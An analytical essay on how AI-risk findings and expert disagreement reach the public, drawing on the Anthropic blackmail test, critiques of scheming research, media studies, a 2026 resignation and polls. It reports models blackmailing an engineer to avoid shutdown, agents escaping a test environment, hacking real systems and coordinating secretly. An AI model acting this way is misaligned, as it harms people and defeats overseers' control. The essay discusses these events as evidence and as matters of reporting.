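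Anthropic stressed that it had limited the models' choices, and its supplementary material acknowledged that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. But because models from different companies behaved alike, the researchers also saw a sign of "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents. Journalists could therefore find both the broad warning and its caveats in what Anthropic published.

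Fortune kept the caveat about limited choices. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Claude Opus 4 had acted "on its own", without anyone prompting it to be malicious. This is accurate, since nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had supplied the secret and the threat and closed off the alternatives. A reader who saw only the words "on its own" might think the model had come up with the plan during ordinary use. Two articles can't show how the press as a whole treated the caveats, but they do show that accurate descriptions of the same test can give readers different impressions.

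Nobody can work out from the test alone how common blackmail would be in real offices. That depends on how often an agent faces a comparable situation, multiplied by how often it then resorts to blackmail. The test estimates only the second factor, and even that estimate could be wrong if models behave differently outside a constructed scenario. Suppose a model blackmails someone in half of the test runs, and one real task in a million resembles the test. One task in two million would then end in blackmail, so agents that carried out ten million tasks a day would produce five cases daily. If only one task in a billion resembled the test, there would be about two cases a year.

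### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). *Lessons from a Chimp* examined the evidence that AI models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

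The ape research seemed successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But her trainers had raised her like a child, badly wanted her to succeed, and noted down her most impressive moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

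Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that attributes human motives to models. They argue that the blackmail scenario shows that models *can* behave unethically, but reveals little about how inclined they are to do so in less contrived circumstances. They also suspect that some results alarm people mainly because of the cover story. A model instructed both to finish its task and to shut itself down may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way, without frightening anyone, if it were instructed to recommend one dessert and had information that another was better.

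Some of these criticisms fit the blackmail study better than others, and Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not all of them apply to every paper. The study included a comparison without threats, in which the models behaved well, so random error is an unlikely explanation for the blackmail. But the comparison can't rule out that the models were playing a part. An email about an affair, just before a shutdown, is an obvious cue for a blackmail plot, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may have been continuing the story. Summerfield and colleagues compare such models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Still, whether an AI agent was acting would make little difference to a person who received a real threat from it.

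The researchers answer several objections in advance. To the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe, they reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repeated observation can distinguish the two. Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous even if it is not inclined to scheme. They agree that such a model poses a risk, but consider it a smaller one because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This seems too reassuring, since people can also tell a compliant model to do harm, and instructions can conflict in unforeseen ways. They concede outright a third objection, that apes' abilities stayed the same while those of AI models are growing fast.

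The dispute over whether AI agents can misbehave outside constructed scenarios weakened in 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and hijacked a German website. Those were real systems, so the case that agents can do this no longer depends on studies like Anthropic's. But the agents did not blackmail anyone, and their actions don't settle whether models have lasting goals of their own.

Summerfield and colleagues write in their critique that they want better methods because they take the risks of AI seriously, including the possibility that it threatens human existence. A news story that said government scientists had dismissed AI scheming would misrepresent them as badly as leaving out the contrived office setting would misrepresent Anthropic.

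### Where exaggeration begins

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether the exaggeration people usually blame on journalists had started before the journalists wrote their stories. They collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories.

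A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, it might turn a correlation between wine and cancer into a claim that wine causes cancer, apply a result from mice to people, or give readers advice that the article didn't contain. Between 33% and 40% of the press releases were exaggerated, depending on the type of exaggeration.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) then covered 534 press releases from leading journals. A replication by Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), which has the same title as the 2014 study, covered 348 newer university releases. The table gives the percentage of news stories that exaggerated, first when the press release did and then when it did not.

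| Type of exaggeration in the news | University releases, 2011 | Journal releases, 2011 | University releases, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation presented as cause | 81% against 18% | 80% against 26% | 82% against 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 86% against 10% | Too few to compare | 72% against 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% against 17% | 46% against 25% | 49% against 60% |

The pattern for causal claims held in the newer sample, but the one for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If an article linked chocolate to better health and a press officer added a sensible warning not to eat too much, the warning counted as exaggeration.

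These studies can't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because a striking result might lead a press officer and a journalist to overstate it independently. However, journalists rely heavily on press releases, and when a release was careful about causation, roughly four in five of the resulting stories were careful too.

Journalists also often understate findings, according to another group of researchers cited by Poynter, a journalism institute, who used a computer model to compare the certainty expressed in scientific papers and news stories. For instance, journalists may write "roughly" instead of giving an exact number.

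All of this evidence comes from ordinary science, where researchers can compare a press release with the journal article written before it. An AI company often publishes its findings in a post on its own website, which serves as both the report and the publicity. If journalists follow that post as closely as they follow university press releases, its opening sentence will strongly affect news coverage.

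### Whether caution costs coverage

Press officers might leave out caveats because they expect editors to ignore a cautious story. In the two British university studies, exaggerated releases got more coverage in all six comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points, but the differences were not significant. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Among the journal releases, those with exaggerated advice got less coverage, while those with exaggerated causal claims got somewhat more. Exaggeration could therefore increase coverage modestly.

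Adding caveats to press releases does not appear to reduce news coverage. In a combined sample of press releases from universities and journals, Sumner and colleagues found that only 14% of those about correlations warned readers about inferring a cause. About 63% of the releases with such a warning got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. News stories included the warning 46% of the time when the press release had it, and 10% of the time when it did not.

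*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four suggested edits: an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, both of these changes, or only a trivial change of wording. They then examined 2,257 resulting news items.

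News outlets covered 53% of the releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about causation and 56% of the rest. Such a statement appeared in 15% of the news items from the first group and 10% of those from the second. Neither difference was significant, but the trial was a weak test because press offices rejected about two in five of the suggested statements and often included one in the other releases without prompting.

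When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the releases by what they actually contained, 20% of news items included the explicit caveat if the release did, and almost none did otherwise. This suggests that most stories drop a caveat even when the release states it explicitly. Releases with the caveat got more coverage (66% against 52%), but the comparison wasn't randomized, and better studies may attract both careful press officers and interested journalists.

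In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested how caveats affect readers and editorial decisions. In the first of four experiments, 164 people read nine short health stories, some of which ended with a warning that more research was needed. In experiments like this one, readers thought the researchers were more cautious when a story included a caveat, but found the story just as interesting. In the last experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom decided which press releases were worth publishing. Caveats made no difference to their choices, and the students rarely mentioned a caveat when explaining a rejection.

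Press officers can change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causal claims less often after the first study. But the blackmail study's caveat, that the researchers left the model no other way to reach its goal, may be harder to keep than a line about further research. It removes much of what makes the story surprising, and none of these experiments tested a caveat that weakens the headline so much.

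### Whether human-like language changes views

Summerfield and colleagues object to the statement in Anthropic's study that models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". They think such wording implies beliefs and desires that the evidence doesn't establish. Readers might also find AI more threatening when writers describe it in human terms.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that question with 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbot technology or the recommendation systems behind sites such as Netflix. Some saw human-like wording, such as a remark that nobody fully understands how models "think". Others saw the same articles with that wording replaced, in this example by a remark about the mechanisms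 behind the models. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about AI, including whether humans might lose control of it and how well safety testing works.

The wording had little or no immediate effect on their views. However, 97 participants who read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI changed their views substantially and afterwards described AI in more human terms. This suggests that a reader of the blackmail story would react more to the events than to the verbs. But Hou and colleagues changed fairly mild phrases in neutral articles. "Blackmail" and "scheming" both describe the event and imply a motive, so an editor can't easily remove the motive and keep the story. The experiment also couldn't measure any effect of years of exposure to such language.

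### One expert on each side

When a finding is disputed, a journalist may quote one expert who defends it and one who doesn't. *False balance* means presenting two sides as equally supported when expert opinion or evidence favours one. An obvious remedy is to report how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether opposing quotations still mislead people who are given those numbers.

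The first three experiments used film reviews. In each, between 195 and 301 Americans estimated a review website's overall scores for ten unnamed films. Critics had liked five of the films and had mixed opinions of the other five. Everyone saw a table of how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. Some participants also read one excerpt each from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

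Participants who read the two excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effect was small in two of the experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger (0.59) in the third, where participants rated each excerpt before estimating the film's score. In that experiment, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for good films from 89 to 84 and left the estimate for mediocre films at about 54. Participants who had read the excerpts also thought critics in general agreed much less.

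In a fourth experiment, Koehler used the opinions of a panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Economists largely agreed with two of the statements, on carbon taxes (93% agreed and 2% disagreed) and on higher taxi fares at busy times (86% and 4%). They were divided on whether automation had held down wages (40% and 24%) and on whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs (38% and 36%). Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

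The pair of comments made participants perceive less agreement on the two statements that most economists accepted, but made little difference on the two that divided economists. Participants who had read the comments were also less likely to say that economists agreed enough on the widely accepted statements to guide government policy. Showing the table before rather than after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

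Koehler measured perceived agreement in three ways, and the comments affected some measures more than others. They clearly affected participants' ratings of how much the experts agreed, on a scale from "very little" to "a lot". They had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant, on participants' predictions of how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. Those predictions are the closest measure of perceived consensus as a share of experts. People may therefore remember that 93% agreed and still feel that the experts are at odds.

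This looks like a mild form of selection neglect. Participants knew that Koehler had deliberately picked one comment from each side, and they could see from the table how rare the dissenters were, but many didn't discount the dissenting comment enough. Readers of real news get less of this information. However, few people have strong feelings about unnamed films or taxi fares, and readers with a firm view on AI might find it easier to ignore an expert they disagree with.

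### Whether a statement of the weight of evidence helps

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on false balance about climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of how much experts agree, even when a mainstream view appeared beside it. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Northwestern University (2022) presented the study as evidence that reporting both sides can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus.

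Some participants then read a *weight-of-evidence statement*, which explained that experts broadly agree about climate change. According to another account from Northwestern University, this led them to give less weight to the contrarians, and Imundo and Rapp consider such statements a promising way to report fringe views without making settled questions look controversial.

Koehler's result is compatible with this because the two studies tested different things. Everyone in Koehler's experiments had the numbers, so the experiments show that some distortion remains even with them, but not how much worse it would be without them. Imundo and Rapp tested whether adding a statement helps, and it did. A journalist who quotes a lone dissenter should probably say how few experts agree, but shouldn't expect this to undo the whole effect of the quotation. How the numbers are presented may matter too.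 Koehler cites an experiment on vaccines and autism in which figures for the scientific majority worked better beside a photograph of scientists who represented it.

### When nobody knows the majority view

A critic can call a story falsely balanced only if they know which way expert opinion or the evidence leans. Climate reporters generally know which way it leans on their subject, while AI reporters know this for a few claims, thanks to surveys such as those by AI Impacts, but often don't know it for the claim in the headline.

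| Question | What surveys found | Effect of quoting one expert on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Should there be more AI safety research? | 72% want more | Understates support |
| Should AI development go faster or slower? | 34% faster, 29% the current pace, 34% slower | Gives the right ratio but hides the middle group |
| How likely is extinction or a similar disaster? | Middle half of answers between 1% and 25% | Turns a range into a contest, especially if the speakers are at the extremes |
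| Does the blackmail test show that models scheme? | No survey result to compare with | Nobody can say whether it misleads |

Koehler's results suggest that opposing quotations do little harm on questions that divide experts. The quotations did the most harm where 86% or more of experts agreed. Agreement on AI safety research, at 72%, falls between the levels Koehler tested, so any effect there may well be smaller than on climate.

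Majority views among AI researchers can also go out of date faster than those among climate scientists. After the AAAI survey, a reporter could reasonably have treated the belief that scaling would lead to AGI as a minority position, but would need a new survey to do so after the progress of 2026.

A survey measures agreement among researchers better than a count of papers does. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers that report scheming. Their own critique has twelve authors from a single institute, so its author list doesn't show how many other researchers agree.

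Even without a survey of experts, a reporter can separate claims the evidence settles from claims it doesn't. Models did resort to blackmail in Anthropic's test, so a story that treated this as one side's opinion would be falsely balanced, whatever the experts thought. It is unknown how often models would do this in real offices, and experts dispute whether models have goals of their own. On those two questions, giving Anthropic and its critics equal space may be fair or badly misleading. In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, a reporter who always gave each side a turn slowed the audience's learning, but the programmers knew which side was right.

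## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026 and public opinion

The argument over whether AI could wipe out humanity reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. Colleagues still at the company publicly agreed with him, politicians in the United States and Britain responded, and within two weeks several pollsters had asked Americans how dangerous they thought AI was. There is little evidence that the post affected the poll results.

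### The letter, the post and the replies

Staff at frontier labs had been voicing concern for weeks. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (NDTV, 2026) reports that investigators traced them to a group of roughly 1,200 agents that had coordinated secretly. Later that month, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts more than 1,100 signatories, while *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) counts more than 1,300. The counts probably differ because people kept signing.

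If the signatories were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, as one of them guessed, then at least 12,000 colleagues had not signed. Presumably some disagreed, some were wary of putting their names to it, and some never got around to signing. Signing also commits a person to less than Coxon's post did, because someone can want a slower pace without expecting extinction.

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that "the people building AI" sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that many senior ones sound calmer in the press than in private.

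This consensus message gives no number, so readers could easily take "the people building AI" to mean nearly all of them. But TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Coxon more fully, including his remark that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests he didn't mean everyone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models was low. TheWrap quoted this caveat, but NDTV (2026) reported the 10% figure without it.

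The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined the two posts, reporting that an Anthropic "whistleblower" had forecast a more than 10% chance of everyone dying before the next football World Cup, in 2030. Coxon had given a date but no probability, and Hubinger had given a probability for a later date.

Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team at Anthropic, then wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reports. Alexander Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, according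 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

All four of these supporters work or have worked on safety, and safety researchers were by far the most worried group in Field's survey. Their posts are good evidence that fear is common among safety researchers at these companies. They are weaker evidence about the other people who build the models, although Coxon himself was one of them. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) gives some further support for his account of private fear. It reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly "spooked" over months of conversations.

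In early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit because the company's "culture is broken", according to *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers at about the same time.

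### Why this resignation spread and earlier ones did not

Coxon was neither the first nor the most senior person to leave an AI company with a warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg gives figures for three later posts.

| Who left | When | Main complaint | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
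| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies are gambling with people's lives | Over 100 million within days |

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. Fewer people may have read it, since one person can view a post several times, but even a generous allowance for repeats leaves it far ahead of the others.

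The two best-known people to leave AI companies in February gave different warnings. Hindustan Times' *When AI becomes overly good, what will be left for humans* quotes a letter in which Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and criticised its advertising plans in the New York Times. She argued that people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and that adverts based on this could manipulate them. Coxon's main claim, that AI researchers expect a catastrophe, was simpler and more frightening than either, and people who still worked at his company confirmed it within hours.

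The audience had changed too. Lichtenberg points out that US opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September a warning about AI companies reached people who already had reasons to dislike them. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert adds that the Hugging Face attack and the summer's mathematical breakthroughs had persuaded more people outside the industry that AI mattered.

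Publicity also helped the post spread. Lambert writes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and suspects Coxon asked safety groups to amplify the post. A long interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, came out on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert considers this ordinary media work, not a political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely.

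Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the idea of an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it more. An early push from a few large accounts can start one. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma or Hinton. The July letter had over a thousand signatories, so it was better evidence of opinion inside the labs than any single resignation, yet it drew much less attention.

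### What the sceptics disputed

Some people with similar experience thought Coxon was wrong. The BBC spoke to current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubted that AI would cause mass death, according to the Albanian news site Mesazhi. Some had responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". An unnamed former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that end in human deaths.

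People who laughed at the post might still have agreed with part of it, so their laughter is hard to interpret as a measure of public opinion. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and then founded a safety research company, told the BBC that people joked partly because the warnings were so old. He said AI company staff "did not wake up last week" thinking that AI would kill everyone. He also listed dangers that do need attention, such as hackers getting around a model's safety restrictions.

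Coxon saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot, but security experts disagreed with him about what the recent incidents meant. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried, because defenders have never had to face 10,000 coordinated agents that don't sleep.

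Anthropic's own explanation moved between these two views. When it disclosed in July that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it mostly blamed the way it had set up the tests. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true, since a badly isolated test lets a reckless model reach real systems.

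Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon. But he also called the post a "disconcerting (and plausible)" first-hand account of dangerous thinking at both companies, in a passage that Talking Points Memo quotes. Marcus added that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which it would have to happen. This is a fair objection to treating insiders as the only relevant experts. An estimate like Hubinger's depends on whether an AI system would try to harm people and whether it could succeed. An alignment researcher may be the best judge of the first question, but a virologist or a power engineer would know more about the second.

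Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously the chance of AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure or biological disasters. He says many lab employees sincerely hold views like Coxon's, though he is not sure they are a majority.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to the numbers themselves. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want. In her book *Prophecy*, she contrasts two sets of forecasts. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%.

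Part of the gap comes from the questions, because most people dying by 2200 is a much broader outcome than everyone dying by 2100. The 89 superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the population. But the gap is far too big for wording to explain easily. Véliz concludes that nobody has a clue, although she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer. Her first conclusion is as good a reason not to rely on the 0.38% as it is not to rely on Hubinger's 10%.

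Most of the sceptics with technical knowledge thought AI posed serious dangers short of extinction, though Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning outright as a "doom loop". This was not a dispute between two equal camps with opposite views, and headlines about a split tend to convey the technical sceptics' position poorly.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics also questioned the motive behind Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from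 AI*, calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed.

Alexander distinguishes three versions of the accusation: that companies want to make their products look powerful, to distract people from smaller harms such as plagiarism, or to invite regulation that only the biggest companies could survive. He considers all three clearly false and gives three reasons.

His first point, that experts outside the companies are just as worried, goes further than the surveys of researchers support. His examples are also less independent than he suggests. Hinton worked at Google until the year he began to warn people, and Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon had all worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton, is a better example of an outsider. People who have left a company have less reason to promote its products, but they may have kept beliefs they picked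 up there. Lambert, who finds that lab staff operate with "religious energy", would expect them to keep those beliefs.

Alexander's second reason is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. He can't have invented the belief to sell a product he didn't yet have. This makes the idea of a plot quite implausible, though it doesn't settle how much he would emphasise the risk now if doing so were bad for business.

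The third reason is that such a plot would be stupid. Big Technology (2026), a newsletter, also argues this in more detail, saying that the warnings encouraged politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which threatened the growth that both companies needed before selling shares. This fits the reaction in September. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, while Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Yet the damage to Anthropic was limited. It went public in November in the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press, so the warnings evidently did not scare investors off, though nobody can tell what they would have paid without the warnings.

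Coxon's finances are some evidence that he wasn't trying to raise the value of AI companies, though they don't rule out other motives. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, and could have profited from those if frightening people made all AI companies look more valuable, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to raise its value. Big Technology notes a different incentive for critics of AI companies, who can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

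If the marketing theory is right and companies exaggerate the danger to sell products, their staff should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon says they sound more alarmed in private, and the Axios reporters' experience is consistent with that. This is probably the best evidence against deliberate deception, although outsiders have to take both accounts on trust.

Serazio's more modest claim still holds, because a warning can be sincere and still make a product sound impressive. Véliz similarly says that for some people the warnings might be a marketing strategy "at least in part". Alexander's arguments show that the warnings are probably honest, but they don't show that the warnings never help sales. Honest warnings can also be wrong, even when most people at a company believe them, particularly if people who doubt the danger and people who fear it apply for different jobs.

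### What Americans told pollsters

Long before Coxon's post, 61% of Americans thought that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Two polls from earlier in 2026 give a more recent baseline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's likely effect on the country over the next decade, and The Argument, an online magazine, asked whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, as Lakshya Jain (2026) explains in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The table lists these alongside two polls from September, Politico's poll conducted by Public First and the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

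| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 February – 20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | 42% expect negative effects, 17% positive |
| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think extinction from AI is likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 17% say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
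| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | 39% say AI is having a negative effect on society, 11% a positive one |

Politico combined three response categories to report that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But the largest of the three groups rated the risk only "moderate". By the same figures, 63% of respondents did *not* say that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. A headline using that second figure would have been equally accurate and much calmer.

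The 63% is close to the 61% of 2023, so three years of warnings may have changed almost nothing. The similarity may also be a coincidence, because one poll asked about threatening civilisation and the other about destroying humanity, which is a stronger claim. The difference between The Argument's 27% and the 37% who told Politico that the risk was at least significant also does not measure change, because The Argument asked registered voters what was likely, while Politico asked all adults how large a risk they saw.

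Other September polls asked different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of the month, reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others. Respondents could say they were concerned about human survival even if they considered the threat very unlikely.

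Support for slowing AI development also depended on the wording. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. A slowdown is a milder proposal than a pause, and many of those who opposed a pause may have been unsure about a slowdown.

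There are signs of a partisan divide over the risks of AI. Among voters polled by Politico, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, although 17% of each group said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans surveyed between 18 and 21 September called the risks of AI very serious. In early 2025, Americans' ratings of AI scientists had hardly differed by ideology. The surveys asked different questions, but if views of the danger are now splitting along party lines, AI experts may find it harder to persuade people on both sides.

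Fear of extinction had not made AI a political priority by early summer. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

### A rise of three points

The Reuters/Ipsos result is the most useful for judging change, because the pollsters had been asking about AI's effect on society since March. The share of respondents who saw a negative effect was 36% in August and 39% in September, the highest so far.

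The September poll has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The August figure has its own margin, and a comparison between the two polls has to allow for both. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin for the difference is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The observed change of 3 points is smaller than that. The true change could plausibly range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion hadn't moved, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more roughly one time in seven. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point change.

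The result is consistent with no change in opinion, but also with a substantial rise in concern, which other surveys from 2026 suggest. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults. But that decline has broader causes, including worries about jobs, so it is a reason to expect that AI's ratings would have fallen in September even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

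### Why the polls cannot isolate the resignation

Too much else happened at the same time to isolate the resignation's effect on public opinion. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) notes that in the days before Politico's poll, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down and Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Respondents may have been reacting to the companies' leaders, to Coxon, to the July attack on Hugging Face, or to the many arguments about data centres during an election campaign. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

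Some of these events were connected to the resignation. The Blaze says that warnings from current and former Anthropic staff prompted Amodei's call. If so, some of the effect of his statement was an indirect effect of Coxon's post, and subtracting it would understate the post's influence. But including it would overstate that influence if Amodei would have spoken anyway. Polls can't show whether he would have spoken without the post.

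Pollsters could have learned more by questioning the same people in August and September and asking which news they had seen. Even then, people who follow AI news closely may have been changing their minds faster than others for reasons unrelated to the resignation. An experiment could show Coxon's post to randomly chosen participants, but by mid-September it would have been hard to find many who hadn't heard of it, and reading a post once differs from being exposed to two weeks of coverage.

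The published results from these polls also don't show how much respondents think experts agree. This matters more here than for most news stories, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were all making claims about what AI developers believe. Someone who saw their posts might have concluded that nearly every expert expects a catastrophe, while someone who saw the Pentagon's reply or the BBC's interviews might have concluded that experts were evenly split, and both could have given Politico the same answer.

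## Ways of reporting expert disagreement and what they do to trust

Suppose a panel of ten AI researchers estimates the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Their answers are 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 50% and 60%. All ten also want outsiders to test new models. The panel could publish its views in at least four formats.

| Format | What goes in | What the reader sees | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
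| Single consensus statement | Wording that all ten accept | AI could cause a catastrophe, so outsiders should test new models | The size of the risk, and the fact that two members put it at 50% or more |
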